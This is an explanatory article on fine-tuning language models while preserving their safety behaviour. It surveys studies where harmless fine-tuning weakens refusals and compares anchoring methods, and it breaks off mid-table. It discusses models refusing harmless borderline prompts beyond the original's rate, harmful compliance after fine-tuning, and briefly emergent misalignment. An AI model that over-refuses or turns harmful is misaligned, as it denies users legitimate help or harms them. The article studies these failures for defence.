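# Safety-preserving fine-tuning: how to test whether it conserves a model's values or changes them

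## What fine-tuning does to refusals, and what preserving them would mean

A large language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, where it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large body of text. A pretrained model will continue almost any text, including a request for help with fraud, so developers train it further to follow some instructions and decline others. In supervised fine-tuning, they give it sample requests paired with the responses they want. In preference training, which includes reinforcement learning from human feedback and the simpler direct preference optimization, they train it to favor responses that people rated higher. Safety training is the part of this training that deals with harmful requests. Its most visible product is the refusal, a response in which the model declines to help, with or without giving a reason.

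Many models are then trained again for a new task. For example, a school publisher that wants an arithmetic tutor might train a safety-trained model on a few thousand worked problems. This fine-tuning can alter every weight in the network (full fine-tuning) or freeze the existing weights and train small added matrices, as in low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which costs much less.

Fine-tuning a model on harmless data, such as arithmetic problems, often weakens its refusals. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, gathered 330 harmful instructions across eleven categories that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit, and had GPT-4 grade each response from 1 to 5 for harm. They then fine-tuned two safety-trained models for one pass through Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions and answers. The share of responses graded 5, the most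 harmful, rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7b-Chat. Most later papers report a similar figure, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer, and call it the attack success rate (ASR) even when nobody is attacking the model.

Fine-tuning on as few as 100 harmless examples can weaken a model's refusals. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fully fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 Alpaca examples, and its attack success rate (ASR) rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell too, but only from 69% to 55%. Guo and colleagues used a higher learning rate and smaller batches than Qi and colleagues did in their main runs. Qi and colleagues had already found that such settings tend to make the damage worse, so 75% is better read as a possible result than a typical one. With LoRA, the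 same 100 examples lowered ASR to 2.4%, though 5,000 examples raised it to 44.8%. Harmless data sometimes makes a model safer. When Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on school mathematics with LoRA, its rate of harmful responses dropped from 27.0% to 8.5%. These are all small or old models by current standards, and Guo and colleagues leave open whether the largest ones are equally fragile.

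### Why harmless data weakens refusals

The usual explanation starts from catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to quickly and drastically lose what they learned earlier when they learn something new. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) reviews the history. In 1986, Geoffrey Hinton and his co-authors guessed that the problem would be mild because the effects of many small weight changes on old tasks might mostly cancel out. Around 1990, McCloskey and Cohen, and separately Ratcliff, showed that the effects do not cancel out, and that even a little training on new data wrecked performance on old tasks. Yet the same network can learn both tasks if the trainer mixes their examples, so lack of capacity can't be the general explanation.

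Methods that reduce forgetting often make a network worse at learning, a trade-off called the stability–plasticity dilemma. Researchers disagree about how severe it is. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, pretrained tiny models on English and Spanish text and then fine-tuned them on Spanish. A model with 20 tokens of pretraining text per parameter improved its Spanish without losing English, provided that the training also penalised changes in its earlier predictions. A model with 17,000 tokens per parameter was close to its capacity and lost some English with every gain in Spanish. Lower learning rates reduced forgetting but required many more steps, while replay (mixing examples of the old behaviour into the new training data) allowed fast training with little forgetting. The study measured language prediction and, in a larger model, general knowledge,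 but it didn't test refusals. Still, its results give some reason to think that a model with spare capacity can learn a new task and keep its old refusals exactly as they were.

"Forgetting" may also be a misleading word here, because it suggests that something has gone. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models*, trained models on sequences of classification tasks. Forgetting looked severe at the output layer, but a new classifier trained on the network's internal features recovered nearly all of the old performance. Retraining only the output layer closed about three quarters of the gap to a model trained on all the tasks together, and 96–99% of it where the earlier training had used replay or a related method.

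Guo and colleagues found something similar for refusals when they decoded the network's internal state layer by layer as it processed harmful requests. In the fine-tuned model, the signal for refusing still rose through the later layers, but the signal for complying rose earlier and went higher. Copying the final-layer state of the safety-trained model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9% of the lost margin in favour of refusing. Ten safety examples were enough to return ASR to 0% after a 100-example fine-tune. Forcing the response to begin with an apology, without any training, cut ASR from 59.6% to 2.1% in one model but only from 85.7% to 34.9% in another. The apology result fits an older idea, developed in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), that safety training acts largely on the opening tokens of a response, so protecting those tokens should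 make the training harder to undo. Guo and colleagues judged their ten-example repair by ASR and ability benchmarks, so it is unclear whether the repaired model also started refusing requests it used to answer.

There is less agreement on what moves the weights in an unsafe direction. On one account, a minority of harmless examples conflict with the safety training. Guo and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning on the 100 Alpaca examples with the least conflict, and the attack success rate still reached 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for 100 random examples. This suggests that conflict makes the damage worse but isn't necessary for it. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tracked the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model through 5,000 harmless examples and found that they drifted steadily in the direction that training on harmful data would have taken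 them. The model's safety score fell only from about 5 to 4 while the drift was fastest, then dropped below 1.

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of why such drift happens even when the first steps of training point away from anything that matters for safety. In this account, the curvature of the new task's loss bends the training path into the few directions that refusals depend on, and early in training the damage grows with the fourth power of training time. The proof needs some idealised assumptions, but if the theory is roughly right, neither screening the training data for harmful content nor checking only the first steps will help.

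An anchoring method is any addition to fine-tuning meant to preserve the model's safety behaviour. It can penalise moving away from the original model, replay stored safety examples, use a projection to remove part of each weight change, or edit the weights after fine-tuning.

### The alignment tax, and the part that ability tests miss

Safety training can cost a model some of its usefulness, and researchers call the loss an alignment tax. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, define it as a plain subtraction. Write $\Phi(\theta)$ for the score of a model with weights $\theta$ on some set of general tests. Then

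$$\Delta_{\text{tax}} = \Phi(\theta_{\text{pre}}) - \Phi(\theta_{\text{safe}}),$$

where $\theta_{\text{pre}}$ are the weights before safety training and $\theta_{\text{safe}}$ the weights after it. A model that scored 70 before and 66 after has paid 4 points. The tax can be zero, and it can be negative. That is an advantage over the definition in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), which has the word "inevitably" built into it. A later survey, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), finds the evidence too mixed for that and recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming a loss.

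The choice of $\Phi$ matters because the common one, a set of ability benchmarks in mathematics, coding and general knowledge, can miss a large loss of helpfulness. A model can keep its full score on these benchmarks while over-refusing, which means refusing harmless requests that it should answer. Over-refusal mostly affects borderline prompts, which are harmless but resemble harmful ones in wording or subject, such as a question about how to kill a frozen process on a computer. Mathematics tests contain very few of these. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026) makes this point about standard harmless tasks in general, which rarely trigger a model's safety behaviour and so can't measure the drawbacks of that behaviour.

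Their own test used borderline prompts. They took four large open models, made a copy of each with its refusal mechanism disabled, and had a judge model pick the more helpful response from each pair. On the hardest set of prompts, outright refusals explained most of the safety-trained models' loss in helpfulness. On two easier sets, the gap in refusals was much smaller than the loss in helpfulness, because both versions usually answered but the safety-trained one gave less usable or less complete answers. Counting only refusals therefore also understates the tax, though by less than ignoring refusals does.

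Anchored fine-tuning is a second stage of training that can make a model less helpful. The loss can be measured the same way, by subtracting the share of borderline prompts the model answers after fine-tuning from the share it answered before.

### The three-model comparison

To see whether an anchoring method has preserved anything, a tester needs three models. The original model is the safety-trained model as it stood before the fine-tuning in question. The plain fine-tune is the original trained on the new task with no protection. The anchored model has had the same training on the same task plus the anchoring method. (Tables in this field often label the original "base", a word that elsewhere means the pretrained model before any safety training, so the label is worth checking.)

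The plain fine-tune is the right control for testing whether the anchor had any effect, but showing whether the anchor went too far also requires the original model. The invented figures below give two possible originals for the same pair of fine-tuned models.

| Model | Harmful requests answered | Borderline prompts refused | Ordinary prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, case A | 4% | 18% | 1% |
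| Original, case B | 4% | 7% | 1% |
| Plain fine-tune | 40% | 3% | 0% |
| Anchored model | 3% | 18% | 1% |

In the bottom two rows, the anchor cuts harmful answers from 40% to 3% and raises refusals of borderline prompts from 3% to 18%. Some rise is expected, since the plain fine-tune had lost refusals of every kind. In case A the whole rise is recovery, because it returns the model to the original's refusal rate. In case B only four of the fifteen percentage points are recovery, and the other eleven are overshoot, meaning that the anchored model refuses more than the original did. The bottom two rows are the same in both cases, so analyzing them alone cannot distinguish recovery from overshoot.

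Some published comparisons leave out the original model. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) reports refusals of harmless prompts for a plain fine-tune and three protected models, but not for the safety-trained model they started from. Vishnubhotla and colleagues include it. Their Llama-8B model gave harmful responses to 5.1% of harmful prompts before fine-tuning and 6.9% after plain fine-tuning on mathematics. With the safest setting of SafeLoRA, an anchoring method that projects weight changes onto a direction associated with safety training, the rate was 2.5%, lower than the original model's.

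But all of their safety prompts were harmful. They used only the 200 unsafe prompts from XSTest, a benchmark that also includes 250 harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones. The drop to 2.5% could come from extra refusals, which might also affect harmless prompts, or from safer answers without extra refusals. They show that harmfulness and refusal are different measurements. Compliance was generally more frequent than harm across their models, because a model can respond to a dangerous question without providing anything dangerous.

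### Two criteria for preservation

"Preserving safety" refers to two quite different standards. For a model $M$, let $H(M)$ be the share of harmful requests it answers harmfully, $B(M)$ the share of borderline prompts it refuses, and $O(M)$ the share of ordinary prompts it refuses. Let $M_0$ be the original model and $M_a$ the anchored model.

The one-sided criterion asks that harmful compliance not rise above the original's:

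$$H(M_a) \le H(M_0).$$

The two-sided criterion asks that behaviour on each kind of prompt stay close to the original's, in both directions:

$$|H(M_a)-H(M_0)| \le \delta_H,\quad |B(M_a)-B(M_0)| \le \delta_B,\quad |O(M_a)-O(M_0)| \le \delta_O.$$

Each $\delta$ is an equivalence margin, the largest difference that will still count as preservation, and the tester has to fix it before looking at any results. (Both criteria concern the models' true rates. Estimating those from a finite set of prompts takes a statistical test.)

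A model that refuses everything has an $H$ of 0, which is no higher than any original's, so it passes the one-sided criterion. With margins of 5 points, it fails the two-sided criterion against the original in case B, because it refuses every borderline and ordinary prompt, whereas the original refused 7% of the borderline prompts and 1% of the ordinary ones. It also fails against any other original that answers more than 5% of ordinary prompts, as any useful model does.

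Testing on harmful prompts alone would not have caught it, because on those it differs from the original by only 4 points, which is inside the margin. When the original's ASR is near zero, it can barely fall, so overshoot hardly shows on harmful prompts. Two of the three starting models in Guo and colleagues' experiments had an ASR of exactly 0%, and for models like these overshoot can show only on borderline prompts. The case B anchored model also fails on the borderline prompts, though by less, with an 11-point rise that is more than twice the margin.

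There is a decent case for the one-sided criterion. An operator who fears one catastrophic answer far more than a hundred needless refusals might want no other test, and the original model's behavior isn't necessarily worth preserving. The two-sided criterion fails a model even for improving. If the original answers 27% of harmful requests and its anchored version answers 7%, the anchored model fails because the rate has moved 20 points. That is the correct result when the claim being tested is preservation. The developer may welcome the improvement but should describe it as a change.

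The research that anchoring methods borrow from is not consistent on this. One of its standard measures is backward transfer, which Kim and colleagues define as the score on an old task after all later training, minus the score just after learning it, averaged over the old tasks. If safety training is the first task, the new data is the second, and the score is the share of harmful requests refused, then backward transfer is the change in that share during fine-tuning. It is positive when the model ends up refusing more harmful requests than before. Van de Ven and colleagues list positive backward transfer among the things a good method should achieve. That makes sense for arithmetic, where more accuracy is always better, but a model can refuse too often.

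Other definitions are two-sided. Marek and colleagues treat forgetting as any change in a model's outputs on earlier data. Springer and colleagues assume that the original model is already optimal at each alignment skill, and derive that the loss on a skill equals the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original's responses and the new model's. This divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is never negative, so a shift toward either more or less refusal counts as a loss. Alssum and colleagues state a two-sided goal, that the safety loss after fine-tuning should approximately equal the loss before, but use a one-sided measure in their tables, where they mark lower ASR as better throughout.

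### What can change besides the number of refusals

Even the two-sided criterion, when applied to totals, detects only changes in how often a model refuses. Fine-tuning can also change which subjects it refuses. Suppose the case B original refuses 7 of 100 borderline prompts, all about medicines, and an anchored model also refuses 7, all about elections. The totals match, so the model passes, but a prompt-by-prompt comparison finds 14 flips, meaning prompts that one model refuses and the other answers. There is evidence that fine-tuning changes the frequency and the subjects of refusals separately. In the experiments of Qi and colleagues, the damage was uneven across the eleven categories. Malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning were among the worst affected for both of their models and every harmless dataset they tried. They could not say whether this pattern came from gaps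 in the safety training or from the pretraining text.

Fine-tuning may also change the stances a model takes when it answers. Asked whether adult children owe their parents care in old age, the original model might set out several views, while the anchored model might just say yes. Neither has refused, so counting refusals would not detect the change. Springer and colleagues base their theory on the premise that alignment is a set of skills, such as refusal, medical accuracy and factual correctness, that can degrade independently. On that premise, a good result for refusals is little evidence that the other skills were preserved.

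In a before-and-after test, a model's "values" can only mean its measurable dispositions: stable tendencies to refuse certain requests, treat some subjects more cautiously than others, and favour certain positions in its answers. Using the word this way implies nothing about inner experience.

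## What each anchoring method holds fixed

Anchoring methods act on a model's dispositions only indirectly, by constraining something that training software can compute, such as the network's weights or its next-token probabilities. The developer relies on that constraint to preserve the model's refusals. What a method can preserve depends on which quantity it constrains, on which inputs, and toward which target. Fine-tuning can still change anything the method doesn't constrain.

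Some notation covers all the methods. Let $\theta$ be the weights during fine-tuning and $\theta_0$ the weights of the original model. The fine-tuning data $D$ consists of prompts $x$ paired with the responses $y$ that the developer wants. In a response, $y_t$ is the $t$-th token and $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before it. Plain fine-tuning minimises the cross-entropy

$$L_{\text{task}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

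which falls as the model gives the wanted tokens more probability. Most anchoring methods minimise $L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda R(\theta)$ instead. Here $R$ is a penalty that grows as the held quantity leaves its target, and $\lambda$ is a number the developer chooses to set how much the penalty counts.

The target can come from the original model's own responses or probabilities, which makes it an own-output target. It can also come from people or another model, which makes it an external target, such as a stock refusal from a public dataset. The original model already matches its own outputs, so a penalty with an own-output target normally starts at zero and grows only when training changes those outputs. An external target can change the model from the first training step, before the new task has had any effect.

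### Penalties on weights

The simplest penalty is the sum of squared changes, $\sum_i(\theta_i-\theta_{0,i})^2$, where $i$ runs over all the weights. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, tried it on a series of digit-recognition tasks, each with the pixels shuffled differently. The network forgot much less of the old task than it did with no penalty, but because the penalty treats every weight alike, the network couldn't learn the new task properly.

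Their alternative, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), charges more for changing the weights that mattered most to the old task:

$$R_{\text{EWC}}(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_{0,i})^2.$$

$F_i$ is the $i$-th diagonal entry of the Fisher information matrix. It is the average squared slope of the model's log-probability with respect to the $i$-th weight on the old task, so it is large when a small change in that weight alters the outputs a lot. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to a spring on each weight, stiffer for weights that matter more. If two weights have $F$ values of 100 and 1, moving the first by 0.01 adds the same penalty as moving the second by 0.1.

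The formula comes from Bayes' rule. If $A$ is the old task's data and $B$ the new task's, then

$$\log p(\theta \mid A,B) = \log p(B \mid \theta) + \log p(\theta \mid A) - \log p(B).$$

The term $\log p(B\mid\theta)$ is the new task's loss with the sign reversed, and $\log p(\theta \mid A)$ contains all the information from the old data. Nobody can compute the second term exactly for a large network, so EWC approximates $p(\theta\mid A)$ with a bell curve centred on the old weights and uses $F_i$ to set its width along each weight. The distance is squared because the logarithm of a bell curve is quadratic.

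When Alssum and colleagues adapt EWC to language models, they treat safety training as the old task. The method holds the weights close to those of the original model. It needs safety data only to estimate $F$, not during fine-tuning. The penalty is the same whether a change in a weight makes refusals more or less likely. But if a developer estimates $F$ from refusals alone, weights used mainly to answer harmless questions will get a small $F$ and can change with little penalty.

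$F$ also describes only the region near the original weights. In *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning*, Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues (2020) found that weight penalties did much worse than replay in image-recognition tests. They suspected this was because local estimates like $F$ become unreliable as training goes on.

Constraining a model's weights constrains its behaviour only indirectly. *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution* (2023) points out that it is trivial to construct two networks whose weights are far apart but whose outputs on some kind of input are nearly the same. Conversely, if refusals depend on a few directions in weight space, a small change along one of them may alter many answers.

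### Penalties on outputs and activations

The obvious alternative is to hold the outputs themselves. Li and Hoiem (2016), in *Learning without Forgetting*, did this for image classifiers. Their method, LwF, runs the original network on every image of the new task before training starts and records the probability $q_i$ that it gives to each old label $i$. During training, the penalty is

$$R_{\text{LwF}} = -\sum_i q'_i \log \hat q'_i, \qquad q'_i = \frac{q_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j q_j^{1/T}},$$

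where $\hat q_i$ is the current network's probability for the same label and $\hat q'_i$ is its adjusted version. The temperature $T$ flattens both sets of probabilities so that the small ones count for more. With $T=2$, the value Li and Hoiem used, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.75 and 0.25.

LwF's main attraction is that it needs no old data, but it holds the old outputs fixed only on the new task's inputs. Li and Hoiem acknowledge that these inputs may represent the old task's domain poorly. They expected LwF to do badly when they taught handwritten digits to a network trained on photographs, and it did. An arithmetic tutor's training data probably differs from requests for malware about as much as handwritten digits differ from photographs.

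The same name can also cover different quantities. In the version of LwF that Alssum and colleagues tested, the penalty is

$$R = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\,\lVert h_\theta(x)-h_{\theta_0}(x)\rVert_2^2,$$

where $h(x)$ is the last hidden state, the vector of activations from which the network computes its scores for the next token. This still uses the original model as the target and the new task's prompts as the inputs, but it holds activations instead of probabilities. Anyone comparing two papers' results for "LwF" should check which version each one ran.

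For language models, the closest relative of Li and Hoiem's version is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the original model. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, used one to stop narrow fine-tuning, for instance on insecure code, from causing bad behaviour on unrelated subjects. Written out over token positions, it is

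$$R_{\text{KL}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\sum_t D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\big\|\,p_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big).$$

With LoRA, computing the penalty takes little extra memory, because the original weights are still there and the software can recover the original model's probabilities by switching off the added matrices. The penalty covers the whole vocabulary at every position of every training response. It applies to changes in refusals and changes in arithmetic alike, and Kaczér and colleagues warn that it can therefore interfere with any task that requires behaviour unlike the original's. With the fine-tuned model's distribution first, the divergence is especially large when that model favours tokens to which the original gave almost no probability, as a new task may require.

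LDIFS, short for "$\ell_2$ distance in feature space", holds activations at several depths of the network. Its penalty is the average squared distance

$$R_{\text{LDIFS}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\lVert \Phi_\theta(x_n)-\Phi_{\theta_0}(x_n)\rVert_2^2,$$

where $N$ is the number of training inputs and $\Phi(x)$ joins activations from several layers into one long vector. In Kaczér and colleagues' version for language models, $\Phi$ takes the activations at every fifth layer and every token position.

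There is some evidence that constraining a model on the new task's inputs can also constrain it on other inputs. In *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution*, researchers fine-tuned the image encoder of CLIP, a model that relates pictures to text, on satellite photographs and applied the LDIFS penalty only to those photographs. The encoder's features for everyday objects and traffic signs also stayed close to the original's. Its weights moved further than they did under a plain weight penalty, so LDIFS was preserving something other than the weights. These experiments do not show whether refusals would generalise in the same way as image features.

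The constraint on first tokens concentrates on the part of a response where safety training seems to act. It comes from *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, in which Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its responses to harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The constraint replaces the task loss altogether, with

$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\sum_t \frac{2}{\beta_t}\log\sigma\!\left(\beta_t \log\frac{p_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{p_{\theta_0}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\right),$$

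where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ and $\beta_t$ sets how tight the constraint is at position $t$. The experiments used 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the second to fifth, and 0.1 for the rest.

The gradient shows what this does. Let $r$ be the fine-tuned model's probability for a wanted token divided by the original's. The method multiplies the ordinary training signal for that token by

$$w_t = \frac{2}{1+r^{\beta_t}}.$$

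At the start $r=1$ and $w_t=1$, so training begins as it would with no protection. Once a token has become ten times as probable as it was at the start, the training signal has dropped to 48% of normal at the first position and 2% at the second to fifth, but only to 89% at later positions. The method therefore slows any large rise in the probability of new opening words. It acts only on the fine-tuning examples, so it protects refusals only to the extent that changes in opening words carry over from one kind of prompt to another. No term in the loss responds if the model starts refusing some other prompt more often.

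### Stored safety examples

A developer who still has safety data can simply keep training on it. Replay adds a buffer $\mathcal{B}$ of stored safety examples, usually harmful prompts $x$ with refusals $y$, and in its basic form the penalty is the cross-entropy on them:

$$R_{\text{replay}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{B}}\log p_\theta(y\mid x).$$

SafeInstr mixes safety examples into the fine-tuning set. Lisa is a variant with two states of training, one of which uses alignment data. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes Lisa as adding a proximal penalty, which limits how far the weights drift. The buffer of safety examples can be small. Alssum and colleagues used 250 by default for a set of 5,000 mathematics problems.

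This kind of replay keeps particular stored refusals probable, and its target comes from outside the original model unless that model wrote them. It can also push the refusal rate above the original's. If the original model refuses a prompt 90% of the time, cross-entropy on a stored refusal keeps falling as the probability of refusing rises from 90% to 100%, so training keeps pushing that probability up. A penalty for departing from the original model's probabilities would be lowest at 90% and would push the probability back down if it rose higher.

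Dark experience replay (DER) makes that comparison. Buzzega and colleagues developed it for image recognition, where the buffer keeps the network's logits for each stored image. Logits are the raw scores that a network computes for each option before the softmax function turns them into probabilities. The penalty is

$$R_{\text{DER}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,z)\sim\mathcal{B}}\,\lVert f_\theta(x)-z\rVert_2^2,$$

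where $z$ is the stored set of logits and $f_\theta(x)$ the current set. Buzzega and colleagues started from a KL penalty and switched to logits because some information disappears in the softmax step. Under mild assumptions the two amount to the same thing. A set of logits also contains more than a label does. For a handwritten 2, it records how much the digit looks like a 3. For a harmful request, it would record how close the original came to answering.

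In Buzzega and colleagues' version, the buffer collects logits throughout training, so the targets come from the network at many different stages. Alssum and colleagues instead take all the targets from the safety-trained model before fine-tuning, so the model is held to one fixed set of its own outputs. A language model produces a set of logits at every token position, so the logits have to be compared over some text, presumably the stored refusal. On the stored prompts, this method penalizes moving the logits toward a firmer refusal as much as moving them the same distance in the opposite direction.

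Alssum and colleagues had aligned their model on 5,000 harmful prompts with refusals and 5,000 harmless prompts that looked harmful, a mixture they considered useful against over-refusal. But their DER buffer contains only unsafe prompts with refusals, so fine-tuning replays refusals and none of the harmless prompts that the model had learned to answer.

A-GEM, or averaged gradient episodic memory, uses the stored examples only to set a limit. *An Introduction to Lifelong Supervised Learning* (2022) writes the problem in a form that, for a single earlier task, comes to

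$$\min_\theta L_{\text{task}}(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad L_{\mathcal{B}}(\theta)\le L_{\mathcal{B}}(\theta_0),$$

where $L_{\mathcal{B}}$ is the average loss on the buffer. At each step the software computes two gradients, $g$ for the new task and $g_{\mathcal{B}}$ for a random batch from the buffer. If $g^\top g_{\mathcal{B}}$ is negative, the planned step would raise the loss on the stored examples, and the method removes the offending part:

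$$\tilde g = g - \frac{g^\top g_{\mathcal{B}}}{\lVert g_{\mathcal{B}}\rVert^2}\,g_{\mathcal{B}}.$$

For example, if $g=(2,-1)$ and $g_{\mathcal{B}}=(0,1)$, the dot product is $-1$ and the corrected gradient is $(2,0)$. If $g$ were $(2,1)$, the method would leave it unchanged.

A-GEM's constraint is the one-sided criterion for preservation, applied to a loss instead of a harm rate. The loss on stored refusals may not rise, but it may fall by any amount as the model learns the new task. The constraint applies to the average loss across earlier tasks. An older method, GEM, keeps a separate constraint for each earlier task, and *Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM* (2018) merged these into one to save memory and time. With a buffer of refusals, the averaged constraint allows the loss on refusals of fraud requests to rise if the loss on refusals of malware requests falls enough to offset it.

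The projection keeps the loss from rising only to a first approximation, for a small step and the current batch, so Alssum and colleagues go too far when they write that it formally ensures the inequality. If Springer and colleagues are right that curvature moves training into the directions refusals depend on, a check on gradients alone will miss some of the damage.

### Safety directions and safety tokens

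The remaining methods try to find the part of the model that produces refusals and hold only that part fixed. SafeLoRA looks for it in the weights. It uses the difference between the weights of an aligned model and an unaligned one to define an alignment subspace. After fine-tuning, it projects each LoRA update $\Delta W$ onto that subspace, giving $P\,\Delta W$. It uses no prompts. The projection limits the directions in which the weights can move, but an update within the subspace can still move them toward the unaligned model or past the aligned one.

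RefusalGuard, from Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, comes close to doing the reverse. It builds on research showing that a small set of directions in a model's activations mediates refusal. Asif and Amiri extract these directions from the original model at each chosen layer $\ell$ and collect them in a matrix $B_\ell$, so that $P_\ell=B_\ell B_\ell^\top$ projects any activation onto the refusal subspace. They leave the model's weights frozen and train small modules that edit the hidden state $h$ into $\tilde h$ as the model runs. The penalty is

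$$R_{\text{RG}}=\sum_\ell \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\tfrac{1}{|\mathcal{P}_\ell(x)|}\sum_{p\in\mathcal{P}_\ell(x)}\lVert P_\ell(\tilde h_p-h_p)\rVert_2^2\Big],$$

where $\mathcal{P}_\ell(x)$ is the set of token positions that the modules edit. If refusal were a single direction and an edit moved the hidden state by 3 units along it and 4 units across it, the penalty would charge for the 3 and ignore the 4. So SafeLoRA keeps the part of a change that lies inside its safety subspace, while RefusalGuard discourages that part and lets everything else through.

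RefusalGuard pushes edits in the refusal directions toward zero, again using the fine-tuning data as inputs. It penalizes increases and decreases along these directions equally. However, it penalizes each edit separately, so an unpenalized edit at one layer passes through the frozen layers above it and may still shift the refusal directions there without penalty.

*Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) describes a related repair applied after fine-tuning. It transfers the original model's refusal direction into the fine-tuned model's weight matrices without further training. The stated aim is to "restore or strengthen" refusals, but only restoring them would count as preservation.

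Safety token regularization (STR) holds refusal words instead of refusal directions. Bach and Tran (2026), in *Guardrails in Logit Space*, took three common words from the refusals of well-aligned models, "I", "cannot" and "can't", and penalised changes in their logits:

$$R_{\text{STR}}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\;\frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m}\sum_{k}\big(s_{t,k}(\theta)-s_{t,k}(\theta_0)\big)^2.$$

Here $m$ is the length of the training example in tokens and $s_{t,k}$ is the logit of the $k$-th safety token at position $t$. A token's probability also depends on the logits of all the other tokens, so it can change even when the token's own logit stays fixed. Suppose "I" and "Sure" are the only likely first words and both have a logit of 5, so each has a probability of about 50%. If fine-tuning raises "Sure" to 7 and leaves "I" at 5, the penalty is zero, but the probability of "I" drops to 12%.

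PACT, the method that Wang and colleagues propose, picks its tokens by measurement. They had a safety-trained model respond to harmful prompts and compared its next-token probabilities, position by position, with those of its pretrained counterpart. Each token $v$ gets a weight $w(v)$ equal to the average amount by which the safety-trained model prefers it. The top 50 tokens keep their weights and the rest get zero. The top ten include "cannot", but also "I", "or", "can" and a comma, so the constraint reaches well into ordinary prose. At each position of the fine-tuning data, the target is

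$$q_t(v)=\frac{w(v)\,p_{\theta_0}(v\mid x,y_{<t})}{\sum_{u}w(u)\,p_{\theta_0}(u\mid x,y_{<t})},$$

and the penalty is the KL divergence between $q_t$ and the fine-tuned model's distribution over the same 50 tokens. If both distributions sum to one over those tokens, as a divergence normally requires, the penalty holds how probability divides among them and leaves their total share free.

The weights multiply the original model's probabilities but not the fine-tuned model's, so even the original model can be penalized. Suppose "cannot" and "can" are the only safety tokens, the original gives them equal shares, and "cannot" has three times the weight. The target is then 75% "cannot" and 25% "can". The original would be penalized for its 50–50 split, and training would move it toward "cannot" before the new task had changed anything.

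PACT also alters the target in a second way, because harmful training examples can suppress the original model's safety tokens. It runs the original on the response so far without the prompt, and mixes the resulting logits with the normal ones. The prompt-free share is $c_t=\sigma(I_{\text{ft}}-I_{\text{free}})$. Here $I_{\text{ft}}$ and $I_{\text{free}}$ are the fractions of the safety tokens needed to cover 90% of the probability within that set, for the fine-tuned model and the prompt-free original respectively. Wang and colleagues intend $c_t$ to be small on harmless data, but both fractions lie between 0 and 1, so $c_t$ can only range from 0.27 to 0.73, and it is 0.5 when the two are equal. The share fades later in the response, but at the start more than a quarter of the mixture always comes from the original's prompt-free predictions.

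### Where no constraint applies

The stored-example methods hold fixed the model's refusal of harmful prompts. The penalties on outputs, activations and tokens mostly use the fine-tuning data. When that data is harmless, they preserve some harmless answers, but these are answers to arithmetic problems or judgements of film reviews, which the original model was unlikely to refuse. EWC and SafeLoRA use no prompts during fine-tuning. In the versions described above, none of these methods compares the fine-tuned model with the original on borderline prompts.

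Suppose a pupil asks the arithmetic tutor why it is dangerous to mix bleach and ammonia. That question is unlikely to appear in a buffer of 250 refusals or among 5,000 arithmetic problems. The original model answered it, but the anchored model has different weights, and no term in its training loss compared its response to the question with the original model's.

Many anchoring methods specify which requests a model must keep refusing but not which it must keep answering. The model can therefore start refusing requests near the boundary between the two that it used to answer, without raising the loss. Developers can partly address this by also replaying harmless prompts with the original model's answers, as Kaczér and colleagues did in one variant.

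| Method | Quantity held | Inputs | Target | Left free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | Weights, in proportion to their importance | None during fine-tuning; old-task data for the importance scores | Original's weights | Weights with low importance scores |
| LwF, Li and Hoiem's version | Output probabilities | New task's inputs | Original's probabilities | Outputs on all other inputs |
| LwF, Alssum and colleagues' version | Last hidden state | Fine-tuning prompts | Original's hidden state | Behaviour on all other prompts |
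| KL penalty | Probabilities of all tokens | Fine-tuning data | Original's probabilities | Behaviour on all other prompts |
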